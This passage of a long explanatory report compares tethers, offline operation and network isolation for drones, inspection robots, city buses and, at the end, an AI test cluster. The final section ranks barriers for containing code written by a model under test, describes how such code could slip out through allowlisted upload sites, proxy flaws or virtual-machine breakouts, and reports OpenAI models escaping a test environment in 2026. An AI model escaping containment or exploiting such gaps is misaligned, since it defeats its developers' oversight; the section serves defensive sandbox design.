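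The other obstacle is the loss of light along the fibre. A 25 km L3Harris pack loses 8 decibels, so about a sixth of the light reaches the far end. If the loss per kilometre stays the same, only about a fortieth arrives after 50 km, and less than a thousandth after 100 km. The devices that convert between light and electrical signals have to work with this weaker light. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine tests fibre-optic drones with up to 40-km range* (2025), a representative of Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology group, named the choice of converter as one of the difficulties beyond 40 km.

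These drones also leave their fibre behind. The Atlantic Council article describes large areas of Ukrainian farmland and forest littered with it. An inspection robot that makes several rounds a day would need a cable it can wind back in, which would have to be tougher and heavier.

### Sending power down a thin wire

A copper wire turns some of the power it carries into heat. The loss equals the current squared times the wire's resistance, so it rises steeply with current. An engineer can reduce the loss by raising the voltage, which delivers the same power with less current.

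Suppose a drone needs 1,500 W at the end of a 100 m cable with 22-gauge copper wires, each about 0.64 mm thick. The current travels out and back, so the circuit contains 200 m of wire with a resistance of about 10.6 ohms.

If the power arrives at 400 V, the current is 1,500 ÷ 400 = 3.75 amps. The cable loses 3.75² × 10.6, or about 150 W, a tenth of what the drone receives. The voltage drops by roughly 40 V along the cable, so the base has to supply about 440 V.

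At 48 V the drone would need about 31 amps. Pushing 31 amps through the wire's 10.6 ohms takes about 330 V, nearly seven times what the supply provides, so the arrangement cannot work. A 48 V supply could deliver at most about 54 W through this wire to any machine.

Thicker wire would help, but it would be too heavy for a small drone. To deliver 1,500 W at 48 V with the same 10 per cent loss, the wires would need about 70 times the cross-section, and the copper would weigh about 40 kg instead of 0.6 kg. Designers therefore send high voltage down thin wires and put a converter on the drone. Cherif, Jaafar and colleagues (2022), in *iTUAVs*, mention small fixed-ratio converters that the company Vicor proposes for this purpose.

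The converter needed for high voltage uses up some of the drone's payload. A person who touches a damaged cable at 400 V can be killed, so the base needs a device that cuts the power when it detects a fault. In open air, 150 W of heat spread along 100 m of cable does little harm, but if most of the cable is still on the reel while the drone draws full power, the inner turns can overheat.

### Where the spool rides

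The cable spool can sit on the machine or at the base. If it sits on the machine, as on fibre drones, the cable unwinds behind and lies still on the ground, so the machine doesn't have to drag it. But the machine has to carry all the cable from the start, including any it doesn't end up using.

A spool at the base saves that payload, but the machine has to pull every metre of cable along its route. On a straight route this is manageable. Corners are the real problem, because the cable presses against each one and friction there multiplies the pull. Engineers estimate the effect with the capstan formula, which takes its name from the drum that sailors wrap a rope around to hold a ship:

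pull at the machine = pull on the base side × e^(friction × total angle turned)

Here e is about 2.718, friction is the coefficient of friction between the cable and the corner, and the angle is in radians (a right angle is about 1.57). With a friction of 0.3, one right-angle corner multiplies the pull by 1.6, two by 2.6, four by 6.6 and six by 17.

The formula doesn't include the corner's radius, so a rounded pillar adds as much to the pull as a sharp edge, though it wears the cable's jacket less. Rollers help by reducing friction: with a coefficient of 0.05, two corners add only 17 per cent to the pull.

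In this example, the inspection robot follows a 100 m route with three evenly spaced right-angle corners. The cable weighs 50 g per metre, and its coefficient of friction is 0.3 against both the floor and the corners. In a straight line, the robot would need to pull with about 15 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift a 1.5 kg bag. The corners raise this to about 34 newtons, because each one multiplies the drag of all the cable behind it. Corners near the robot therefore add more to the pull than corners near the base, where there is little drag to multiply.

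A 60 kg robot could pull against 34 newtons, but the cable would scrape around three corners on every trip and could catch on objects there. If the robot carries the spool, it starts with an extra 5 kg, which is usually manageable for a wheeled robot but too much for a small drone. Ukraine's drone forces have presented a locally designed fibre spool, the Silkworm, that fits both aerial drones and ground vehicles, according to The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026).

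An onboard spool removes the drag only on the way out. To come back, the robot has to retrace its route and reel in the cable at the speed it drives. If the motor reels too slowly, the robot runs over its own cable. If it reels too fast, it pulls the cable tight round the corners, and the capstan formula applies again.

Some operators put the spool on a second machine that goes part of the way. NOAA's deep-sea vehicle Deep Discoverer similarly needs only a short tether to its companion, Seirios. A ground robot can carry the reel for a small drone, so only the last stretch of cable has to be light enough to fly.

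### The space a tethered drone can reach

The maximum length of its cable limits a drone to a half-sphere around the launch point. A cable that runs too flat would snag on buildings and trees, so an engineer also sets a minimum angle between the cable and the horizontal, which rules out the lower part of the half-sphere.

Kishk and colleagues define the reachable space as every point where the distance from the launch point is at most the cable's length and the cable's angle is at least the minimum. With a taut cable, the furthest the drone can reach sideways is the cable's length times the cosine of the minimum angle, and to get there it must fly at a height equal to the length times the sine of that angle. For a 100 m cable and a minimum angle of 30 degrees, the furthest sideways reach is 87 m, at a height of 50 m above the launch point.

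| Height above the launch point | Sideways reach with 100 m of cable and a 30-degree minimum |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 35 m |
| 50 m | 87 m |
| 80 m | 60 m |
| 100 m | 0 m |

The cable's length limits the drone's reach above a height of 50 m, and the minimum angle limits it below that. A drone that descends for a closer look at something therefore has to move back towards its base. A minimum angle of 30 degrees removes half the volume of the half-sphere, although it reduces the sideways reach by only 13 m.

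The minimum angle depends on the surroundings. Kishk and colleagues used a statistical model of building positions and heights and found that, for rooftop launches, the angle averages 10 degrees in suburbs and 31 degrees among high-rise blocks. But a roof with taller buildings on every side may leave the drone little more than the air directly above it.

They also worked out where in this space a drone should hover to give one phone on the ground the best signal. If the phone is close to the building, the drone should use the lowest allowed angle and let out only part of the cable. If the phone is beyond a certain distance, the drone should use the whole cable and adjust the angle. So a longer cable helps mainly with work near the edge of the drone's reach.

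### Endurance against mobility

Much of the research on what a drone loses when tethered concerns mobile phone coverage. A drone can carry a base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network, and phone companies want it to stay up as long as possible. A US phone company used a tethered drone this way in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria.

Kishk, Bader and Alouini (2020), in *Aerial Base Stations Deployment in 6G Cellular Networks using Tethered Drones*, compared tethered and free-flying drones by simulation. They placed phone users at random in a circle of 100 m radius, some distance from an ordinary phone mast. The free drone hovered over the centre of the circle, but when it left to recharge, the users depended on the mast alone. The tethered drone never left, but a 120 m cable joined it to the mast.

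When the free drone was available 80 per cent of the time, the tethered drone gave better coverage as long as the centre of the circle was within 193 m of the mast. When the free drone was available 70 per cent of the time, the tethered drone improved users' chance of a usable signal by up to 30 per cent. It is not possible to build a free drone that never has to land, but one would have given the best coverage everywhere.

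They also tried launching the tethered drone from the nearest available rooftop instead of a mast. Compared with an untethered drone that was on station 90 per cent of the time, a tethered drone on an 80 m cable performed better only if the operator could use at least a quarter of the rooftops in the area. With a 120 m cable, one rooftop in twenty was enough, so the longer cable could greatly reduce the number of landlords an operator has to negotiate with.

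Cherif and colleagues got a much less favourable result for the ordinary tether. They simulated a 100-minute event in a city area three kilometres square, where one drone served phone users who gathered in clusters. The cable was 150 m long.

| Drone | Average number of users served over the 100 minutes |
|---|---|
| Tethered to one place | 8 |
| Free, with a 30-minute battery and no replacement | 8 |
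| Free, with a 60-minute battery and no replacement | 16.8 |
| Free, with fresh drones taking over in turn | About 26 |

Even a free drone that worked for only 30 of the 100 minutes matched the tethered one. The two studies are consistent because users in the first were close to the cable's base, while those in the second could be more than a kilometre away. A cable suits a drone if the work stays in one place near a power supply, but if the work moves, the drone may be in the wrong place however long it can fly.

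Cherif and colleagues assumed that the cable could run level without catching on anything. Their tethered drone would have done worse with the minimum angles from the placement study. All these results come from simulations, so they don't include broken cables or time lost to wind.

One proposed remedy is a drone that unplugs from one ground anchor, flies on a small battery to another and plugs in there. With six anchors, this drone served more users than the free drone without replacements, and with ten it served up to 90 per cent as many as drones in rotation. However, most tethered drones of the time needed people to attach and detach the cable by hand. A drone that lands on an anchor interrupts its service while it does so, and one that lowers its own cable needs a way to catch the end in wind.

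### Planning a path with a cable behind the machine

An ordinary path planner only has to keep the machine itself away from obstacles. If the machine is on a cable, its earlier route also matters, because the cable still lies along it. *Risk-Aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (Xiao, 2019) illustrates this with a drone that can reach the same spot by two paths. One path keeps the cable short and clear of obstacles, while the other bends it round two obstacles and makes it much longer. A planner that records only the drone's position would treat the two situations as identical.

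Xiao developed the planner for a drone that helps a ground robot's operator see. The operator of a robot arm often can't judge depth from the robot's own cameras, so teams send a second robot to film from the side. In *Tethered Aerial Visual Assistance*, Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2020) replaced the second robot and its crew with a small drone that takes off from the ground robot's back. The ground robot also carries the reel and the battery that powers the drone.

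Sensors at the reel measure the length of the cable and the two angles at which it leaves. The software uses these measurements to calculate the drone's position indoors, where satellite signals are unreliable. A long cable sags under its own weight, so the software corrects for the curve.

To get behind an obstacle, the drone has to let its cable touch the corner. The planner adds a contact point when an obstacle blocks the straight line from the drone to the previous contact point, and removes it when that line is clear again. The cable length is the fixed part, from the reel through the contact points to the last one, plus the straight part from there to the drone. The software steers the drone as if the last contact point were the reel.

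Each contact adds risk, as does each extra metre of cable. Xiao and colleagues define the risk of a path as the probability that the drone fails to finish it:

risk = 1 − the product of (1 − r) over every step and every hazard

where r is the chance that one hazard stops the drone at one step, given that it has come that far. For example, ten steps with a single hazard of 1 per cent each give a total risk of 9.6 per cent. The planner weighs six hazards. Four concern the flight itself, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the sharpness of a turn. The other two are the length of the cable and the number of contacts. The planner then chooses the path with the best ratio of useful views to risk.

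The planner guarantees the safest path only for hazards that depend on the drone's position or its last few moves. The two cable hazards depend on the whole path so far, which makes the safest path impractical to compute, so the planner approximates it. A plant that buys a robot with "tether-aware" planning should therefore still test it on the actual route.

The team tested the system twice. Indoors, among box obstacles, the drone flew a path with two cable contacts and filmed a gripper from the side so the operator could see its distance from the object it had to grasp. Outdoors, in a mock-up of a collapsed building, the team ruled out contacts because the edges of a wrecked car might have cut the cable, and a person chose the viewpoint. The trials showed that the drone could fly the planned paths, but the team had not yet measured how much it helped operators of physical robots.

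The cable can also pull back a drone that has crashed. It doesn't protect the drone from hijacking, because it carries only power. Commands and video between the drone and its reel still travel by radio, as do those between the ground robot and the control centre.

Ground robots mostly tangle their cables by driving in loops. A robot that drives round a pillar and carries on has wrapped its cable, and only driving back round the other way will free it. The simplest safe rule is for the robot to return by the route it came, which takes extra time but needs no planning software.

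### What a failed cable cost at Fukushima

Engineers adapted Quince, a Japanese tracked rescue robot, for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after the March 2011 accident. Thick concrete walls made radio unreliable inside the reactor buildings, so the robot trailed a communication cable. On 20 October 2011 it climbed to the upper floors of the Unit 2 building to take measurements. Its cable failed on the way back, and the operators had to leave the robot on the third floor.

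Here the cable was the only available link. The robot had to climb stairs and turn corners with the cable behind it, and nobody could go in to free a snagged cable. In a chemical plant, a technician can usually follow the cable to the fault and fix it within a few minutes. The choice should therefore depend heavily on how easily people can reach the robot.

A disabled robot can also obstruct others. In 2014, according to Xiao and colleagues, an experienced operator damaged an iRobot Warrior worth more than $500,000 after declining to use a second robot for an outside view. Other robots had to steer around the 150 kg machine until engineers modified one of them to take it apart. No cable was involved, but a robot that loses its link in a narrow passage obstructs others in the same way.

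Somebody at the base can pull the robot out by a load-bearing cable, but each corner the cable rounds increases the force needed. A 60 kg robot with locked wheels and a floor friction of 0.6 takes about 350 newtons to drag. The capstan formula shows that, with two right-angle corners in the way, the person or winch at the base would have to pull with about 900 newtons, roughly the weight of a 90 kg person. If the wheels can roll freely when the power fails, that force falls to something like 80 newtons. A plant that intends to recover its robot by the cable should therefore first ask the supplier whether the brakes lock the wheels when the power fails.

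### Cabled and free-swimming vehicles under water

Engineers have the most experience choosing whether to use a cable at sea. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. Sound travels through it but carries far too little data for good live video over long distances. So a robot that a person must watch and steer in deep water needs a cable.

A remotely operated vehicle such as Deep Discoverer can work for as long as the crew and the weather allow, and a pilot can decide on the spot to pick up a rock or look again at an animal. But the ship has to stay overhead for the whole dive and can't do much else. Currents also push against the kilometres of cable.

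An autonomous underwater vehicle has no cable to drag, so it can follow long survey lines or go under ice where a ship can't, and the ship can work elsewhere in the meantime. But it has to run on its battery, and its operators see most of its pictures only after it comes back. If it gets stuck, they may not know where to look, whereas a tethered vehicle's cable leads at least to the place where it broke.

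Operators therefore tend to choose by task. An untethered vehicle suits mapping a large stretch of seabed because the route is known in advance and nobody has to act on the data immediately, while a cabled one suits repairing a wellhead because each movement depends on the last. Mistakes still happen under live control. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, one remotely operated vehicle bumped into another that was monitoring it and then struck the cap it had just fitted. Removing, repairing and refitting the cap took several days.

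### A cable for the inspection robot

The plant's robot returns to base several times a day, so it can recharge there and needs the cable only for data. A single optical fibre in a tough jacket would be enough. Ordinary copper network cable is cheaper, but its standard allows only 100 m per run. Fibre also carries no electric current into areas where flammable vapour might collect.

A cable works well if the robot drives a fixed route along one corridor and back. The spool should ride on the robot, which can carry 5 kg more easily than it can drag 100 m of cable round three corners. A guide along the wall would keep the cable away from valve handles and people's feet. The robot winds the cable in as it returns the same way. If the plant's operators later want it to patrol without stopping to charge, a hybrid cable could supply the power, but it would be heavier and would put a high-voltage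 line on the floor.

**A branching route.** A cable adds little driving on a route with dead ends, because the robot has to come back out of each one anyway. Suppose a main corridor of 60 m leads to three side corridors of 40 m each. The robot has to drive 360 m to see them all and return. It needs only 100 m of cable, plus some slack, if it winds in the cable from each side corridor before entering the next.

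A route that loops back to its start is worse. A free robot can cover a 200 m loop by driving round it once. A robot on 100 m of cable has to drive halfway round and back, then do the same in the other direction, for a total of 400 m. With 200 m of cable it could complete the loop, but it would leave the cable lying round the whole block. The robot would then have to drive back round to collect it, or somebody would have to haul it past four corners, which could multiply the pull needed by up to 6.6.

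The plant could instead install several sockets and let the robot switch between them, as Cherif and colleagues proposed for drones. An intruder could plug into any of these sockets, so each would need a locked cover. The robot would also have to drive between sockets without a live link. If it can do this safely for one minute, the plant should ask whether it could do so for the whole round.

In an open yard with lorries and forklifts, a cable on the ground won't last long. Hanging it from a mast would limit the robot to a circle around the mast, and a crane or a tall load could still catch the cable. The plant should give up the cable here. If nobody has to steer the robot minute by minute, it can make its round without a live link, and the plant can collect its recordings when it returns.

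## Taking a vehicle or robot offline without a cable

A city bus in traffic and the inspection robot in a yard full of forklifts can't trail a cable, but their operators can still keep them off open networks. They can remove the modem or its SIM card, do all the computing on board, use a private radio network instead of the public one, or exchange data only at the depot. Most operators will need to combine several of these methods.

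### What each substitute closes

A SIM card identifies a modem to a phone network. Removing the card stops the modem from signing on for data, which closes the kind of long-range route that researchers used against the Jeep. But the radio is still in the vehicle and will work again once somebody inserts another card. Some vehicles also have an eSIM, a chip on the circuit board that does the same job. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) warn in *ITS Norway mener* that an eSIM can be hidden, and that Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals reach a vehicle with or without a SIM. Removing the whole communications module is therefore safer, though the technician still has to deal with the other radios one by one. Some vehicles may treat a missing module as a fault, so the operator should run one vehicle without it for several weeks before changing the rest.

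On-board computing makes the other measures practical, though it closes no route by itself. A robot that sends its pictures to a cloud server for interpretation stops working when it loses the link, while one that reads the gauges itself can carry on. Reading them on board requires a more powerful computer, which drains the battery faster, and enough storage for the recordings. Four cameras that each record at 5 megabits per second produce 9 gigabytes an hour in total, which a cheap drive can easily hold. Because the recordings travel with the robot, the plant should encrypt the drive in case somebody steals it.

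A private radio network, such as a plant's own Wi-Fi or 5G, carries live video and keeps the stop button working without using the public phone network. An attacker on another continent has no way in as long as nothing connects the private network to an open one. Someone just outside the fence can still jam the signal or look for a weakness in it. The network also covers only the site, so it suits the yard robot but is little use to a bus that has left the depot. Phone companies also sell "private" connections over their public masts. These work wherever the company has coverage, but only settings in its equipment separate them from other traffic, so the separation is a software restriction.

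If a vehicle exchanges data only at the depot, nobody can send it a command over a network while it is on the road. According to ScandAsia, one bus model from the Dutch manufacturer VDL already works this way, accepting software changes only over a physical connection. The technician's laptop then becomes an attacker's main way in. An intruder who compromises the laptop, or the manufacturer's files before the technician downloads them, can reach every bus in turn. Fixes also have to wait for the vehicle's next depot visit.

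### The Oslo bus test

Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two electric buses in the summer of 2025, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old VDL. The engineers examined them in a facility inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside radio signals. They wanted to know whether the buses could send out camera images and whether anyone could interfere with the buses remotely.

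The cameras on both buses had no internet connection. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that Yutong could connect directly to each of its buses through a Romanian SIM card for software updates and diagnostics. This access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory the manufacturer could stop a bus or make it unusable. But the VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

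Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever interfered with a bus. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test showed the manufacturer could remotely turn the buses off, but Ruter said only that it could do so "in theory". The VDL bus was three years older than the Yutong, and a newer model might well accept updates over the air, so the test doesn't show that Dutch buses are safer than Chinese ones.

Yutong disputes the finding. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says it updates a bus only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these updates do not affect the vehicle's controls. Both accounts could be accurate if Ruter described what the connection makes possible and Yutong described how it uses the connection. The possible uses matter more to an operator planning for a crisis, because an approval step that runs on the manufacturer's own systems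 offers little protection against the manufacturer or an intruder in those systems.

Ruter considered the Yutong bus easy to isolate because its systems were not closely integrated and only one route led from outside to its critical functions. Ruter compares current buses to a car from 2016 and expects isolation to get harder as manufacturers add driver assistance. Breivik and Tjomsland give the example of a speed limiter that relies on satellite positions and puts a layer of the manufacturer's software between the driver and the vehicle.

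Several reports claimed more than the test showed. Bus-News wrote that removing the SIM card cuts the bus off immediately, but Tjomsland, who helped conduct the test, and Breivik write that the team never demonstrated this. The team only suggested isolating the communications module as a possible measure against incoming data. Tjomsland and Breivik planned to test SIM removal in the autumn of 2026 and expected it to be less simple than the newspapers claimed.

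Ruter is using software to restrict its buses' connections rather than disconnecting the buses fully. It is building firewalls and a mechanism that delays incoming signals so that staff can examine an update before it reaches the bus. Breivik and Tjomsland write that manufacturers encrypt their updates and don't open them to inspection, so Ruter may see that an update is waiting without being able to read it. The delay is still useful because Ruter can install the update on one bus first.

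Finnish operators have learned more about the drawbacks of disconnecting buses. About a quarter of the buses in the Helsinki region are Yutongs. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* reports that the importer issued instructions for disconnecting them and that some operators have followed them. Johanna Wallin of HSL, the regional transport authority, said that these operators lose remote diagnostics and that disconnecting may also affect warranty repairs. She did not give a cost in euros. Before touching the module, an operator can ask the supplier for written consent to find out how the warranty would be affected.

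Another Finnish operator, Nobina, has worked out how to cut the link if needed. This plan keeps the diagnostics in normal times, but it depends on someone acting before an attacker does. It also fails against a backdoor already on the bus.

Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* reports that authorities in Denmark and Britain are looking into the problem. Norway's transport ministry has ordered the most relevant study. Its letter of 4 May 2026, *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (Samferdselsdepartementet, 2026), tells the national road administration to assess whether buses can run for long periods without a network connection and what the consequences would be. The results are due by 1 February 2027. Until then, there is no good public evidence on how a modern bus behaves after months offline.

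### What an offline vehicle gives up

Breivik and Tjomsland point out that operators want most of what the link provides. Operators can use it to see which parts are wearing out and to supply data for passenger apps. Manufacturers can use it to correct a fault in every vehicle without calling any in to a workshop.

Owners pay for the same kind of remote control that worries Ruter, because it can help stop a thief. OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* describes General Motors' OnStar service, which can stop a stolen car from restarting or slow it to idling speed while its brakes and steering still work. Neither measure works on an offline vehicle, but an owner who only wants to know where it is can hide a battery-powered tracker inside. The tracker uses its own modem to send the vehicle's position to the tracking company, and since it isn't wired to the vehicle's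 electronics, nobody can use it to reach the brakes.

The same approach works for live maps. A bus driver can get traffic news and road closures on a tablet that has no connection to the bus, and can phone the control room for help. Separate devices like these can replace much of what a vehicle loses by giving up its link, but only if it has a driver to use them. A driverless vehicle has to plan with the map it loaded at its last depot visit and recognise closed roads with its own sensors.

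### Waymo's stalled cars

Driverless taxis use their onboard computers for ordinary driving but can request help from a person. During a power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025, too many requested help at once. The power cut left 130,000 customers without electricity at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and videos showed several cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi service, stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

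Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so some cars waited and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

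Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that stopped, so outsiders cannot work out how often the cars needed a person. Its account does show that the shortage was of staff time, since some cars stood still even though they could send requests and receive orders. With no link at all, every car that needed confirmation would have had to act without it or stay where it was until somebody reached it on foot.

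Some of this dependence was Waymo's choice. It introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and after the power cut it changed the software so that the cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. A company could go further and build a car that never requests confirmation. But Waymo's remedy also relies on the link, which the cars use to receive information about regional power cuts. An offline car would not have that information, so it could not tell in advance that the next ten junctions were dark too.

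An earthquake could be worse, because it might bring down the phone network along with the traffic lights. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Testing this would also show how a driverless car copes offline.

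The plant can ask the supplier of its yard robot the same question. If a lorry blocks its way, the robot might wait five minutes, try another route and then drive back to base. If it can only stop and call for help, someone has to be close enough to notice that it is late.

### How long a fix has to wait

If an offline vehicle visits its depot every 30 days and the manufacturer releases a fix at a random moment, the vehicle waits an average of 15 days for it. A connected vehicle could have the fix within hours.

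Irregular visits make the average worse, because a fix is more likely to come out during a long gap than a short one. If the gaps between visits are T days long, then:

average wait = average of T² ÷ (2 × average of T)

If the gaps alternate between 10 and 50 days, the average gap is still 30 days, but the average wait is 1,300 ÷ 60, or about 22 days.

| Vehicle | Average wait for a fix | Longest wait |
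|---|---|---|
| Connected | A few hours | Until it next has a signal |
| Offline, at the depot every night | 12 hours | 1 day |
| Offline, at the depot every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Offline, with gaps of 10 and 50 days in turn | About 22 days | 50 days |

Most city buses return to a depot every night, so a technician there can install software fixes with little delay even if the buses are offline. Three technicians spending 20 minutes on each of 100 buses would finish in about 11 hours. Private cars are much harder to reach, as Fiat Chrysler's two-year effort with USB sticks showed.

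Whether the wait for a fix makes an offline vehicle less safe depends on how an attacker could use the flaw. If a connected vehicle gets the fix in 6 hours and an offline one gets it in 15 days, the offline vehicle goes unrepaired for 60 times as long. To be safer overall, it must be more than 60 times less likely to be attacked on any given day because it is offline. The delay doesn't matter if the flaw can be used only through a modem that has been removed, but if the flaw is in a Bluetooth chip that the operator left in place, the offline vehicle is exposed for longer.

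The comparison changes if attackers knew about the flaw before the manufacturer did. Suppose they could use it for 90 days before the fix came out. The connected vehicle was then exposed for 90.25 days and the offline one for 105, which is only 16 per cent longer. Being offline makes up for the late fix if it reduces the daily chance of an attack by about 14 per cent. This calculation slightly favours the offline vehicle, because other attackers can learn where the flaw is from the published fix, so its last 15 days of exposure may be the most dangerous.

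Isolation doesn't help with software faults that can cause harm without an attacker. If the software misjudges braking distances on wet roads, an offline vehicle keeps the fault until its next visit for an update. The operator has to be ready to take vehicles off the road at once. This is easy when there is a driver to phone, but an offline driverless vehicle would not get the message until it came back.

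Updating slowly can also be an advantage. If an update is defective or malicious, a connected fleet may install it on every vehicle within hours. In an offline fleet with evenly spread monthly visits, only about a tenth of the vehicles have it after three days, and by then another customer may have reported the problem.

The delay hardly matters for the plant's robot, which returns to base several times a day. The plant will probably spend longer testing each update than the robot spends waiting to receive it.

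### Laws that require a link

The law may require a road vehicle to stay connected. The clearest case is California, which lets a company test cars with no driver only if a communication link joins each car to a remote operator. The link has to report the car's location and status, and let the operator and any passengers talk to each other if something goes seriously wrong. Since July 2026, another state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has required driverless cars to carry a voice device that lets police and firefighters speak to a remote person. When emergency officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it, which it could not do if they were offline.

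In the EU, new models of passenger car and light van, but not city buses, have had to include eCall since 2018. After a serious crash, eCall dials the emergency number 112 and sends the vehicle's location. The law forbids it from tracking the vehicle constantly, so it needs no permanent link to the manufacturer. But if a vehicle uses one modem for both eCall and the manufacturer's services, an owner who removes the modem to disconnect from those services also loses eCall.

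The EU applies two UN regulations to new vehicles. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and watch for attacks. Regulation 156 requires them to control and document software updates, with extra safeguards for those sent over the air. Neither requires updates to be sent wirelessly, so having a technician install them from a laptop at the depot can be enough. However, the duty to watch for attacks gives manufacturers a reason to want data from vehicles on the road.

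A bus operator in Europe should also check whether removing a module affects the vehicle's approval, since the authorities approved the bus with the module in it. A government that wanted to require disconnection would also have to check what the vehicle rules allow. Norway follows the EU's common vehicle rules through the European Economic Area, and its ministry has asked the road administration to find out what national measures those rules permit.

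### Restricting suppliers instead

The United States has mostly let vehicles stay connected but restricted who may supply the technology. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule bars manufacturers from selling passenger vehicles in the country if the software for their outside connections or automated driving comes from companies tied to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connection hardware follows with model year 2030. The rule doesn't cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), such as full-size city buses.

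A ban on Chinese and Russian suppliers protects against different threats than disconnection does. It would not have protected the Jeep, an American model on an American phone network, but removing the modem would have. An offline vehicle may still contain a part whose maker hid something in it, and a supplier ban makes that less likely. The ban also lets drivers keep their live maps and quick software fixes, but it leaves them fewer choices and probably raises prices if the excluded supplier was the cheapest.

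Norway is considering a similar approach for its buses. Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), published on 19 August, proposes guidance that a substantial share of publicly contracted buses should come from countries with which Norway cooperates on security. Under the proposal, buyers should also spread their orders over several manufacturers and countries. The road administration expects that, without such measures, about 60 per cent of buses will come from countries without this security cooperation by 2033.

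The ministry considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would attack Chinese-brand vehicles. It is concerned about dependence on single suppliers, because an attack on one of them, or a refusal to send spare parts, could stop much of the fleet at once. Disconnecting the buses would not secure the supply of spare parts, so the ministry wants to limit this dependence whatever the technical study finds.

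It also proposed letting buyers depart from the zero-emission requirement when security makes it necessary, and Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) gives 19 November 2026 as the deadline for comments. The exception is for buyers who can't find a suitable electric bus from another supplier. The ministry says the weakness lies in modern buses generally, so a diesel bus from the same supplier would not help.

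Supplier limits are hard to apply to individual parts. Wallin told MTV Uutiset that all electric buses contain Chinese components, so none is entirely European. The ministry accepts that buses from friendly countries may contain such parts, but Norway's national security authority sees a greater risk when nearly the whole supply chain, especially its later stages, is in a country outside Norway's security partnerships.

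## Choosing between software restrictions and physical isolation for a computing system

The AI cluster stays in one room, so disconnecting it from open networks does not reduce its range or movement, but the developer loses easy access to software packages and outside data. Several barriers are less strict than an air gap, and they differ in how much of that access they allow.

### Seven barriers from weakest to strongest

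Suppose a model under test writes code that runs on one of the cluster's servers, and the developer wants to keep that code from accessing the internet.

| Barrier | What has to work | Who can undo it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting the program could ignore | The program has to obey it | The program itself | Often not at all, unless something else records the traffic |
| Firewall with an allowlist | The rules, the firewall's software and every allowed destination | A network administrator, or an intruder with that login | A strange address in the log, but misuse of an allowed site looks normal |
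| Proxy | The proxy's code, and a firewall that blocks every other route | The proxy's administrator, or anyone who exploits a flaw in it | Odd requests in a log that the intruder may be able to edit |
| Virtual machine | The software that imitates the computer and its devices | The administrator of the server underneath | Unexpected programs or traffic on that server |
| Separate hardware on a shared network | The network's settings, and the security of the other machines on it | A network administrator, or an intruder on a neighbouring machine | Unexpected traffic between machines |
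| Separate network with a controlled gateway | The gateway, and the absence of any second connection | The gateway's administrators, or somebody with a cable | The gateway's log, or a cable that should not be there |
| Full air gap | The absence of every cable and radio, and care with whatever people carry in | Somebody on site | A foreign object in the room, though a carried drive may leave no trace |

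A virtual machine or a separate server can still have an unrestricted connection to the internet, so it is stronger than a firewall only if the developer keeps the firewall as well.

Developers surprisingly often use the weakest barrier, a setting that tells programs to send web requests through a proxy. Many programs check this setting, but a program that doesn't will connect directly, and code that a model has just written may leave out the check by accident.

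A firewall outside the program can refuse the direct connection, but its allowlist controls only where traffic goes. If the list includes a site that hosts packages and also accepts uploads, the code can send files there. A proxy can read each request and refuse the uploads, but interpreting requests takes much more code than comparing addresses. An adversary may have written those requests, and a flaw in the proxy's code can let an intruder run programs on the proxy. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in 2026 through a flaw of this kind, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*.

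A virtual machine limits the damage if the code takes over the operating system, because the server underneath runs a separate one. In the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn of breakout attacks, in which an intruder escapes from a virtual machine into the server or into another customer's memory. Running the test on a separate server removes that route. The intruder then has to cross the network, where a neighbouring machine with an old password may give it a way in.

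The TechRadar article, by the head of the software company Coder, describes a March 2026 scheme for scoring sandboxes. A limit scores 0 if nothing enforces it, 1 if the program can ignore it, and 2 if the program can't bypass it but an operator could change it. It scores 3 if the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly. The top score, 4, means the resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

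Buyers should be careful with that top score because the scheme gives it to small virtual machines, which still rely on software to keep the code inside, as well as to sandboxes with no network device. Nearly all the scores for the 26 products come from their documentation, with little hands-on testing.

### The argument for removing the path

The case for physical isolation has four premises:

1. Every software barrier relies on complex code and settings.
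2. Some of that code, or some of those settings, will be wrong.
3. A capable and persistent adversary will find the error.
4. An absent path has no such error.

If all four are true, anyone with a capable and persistent adversary should remove the path.

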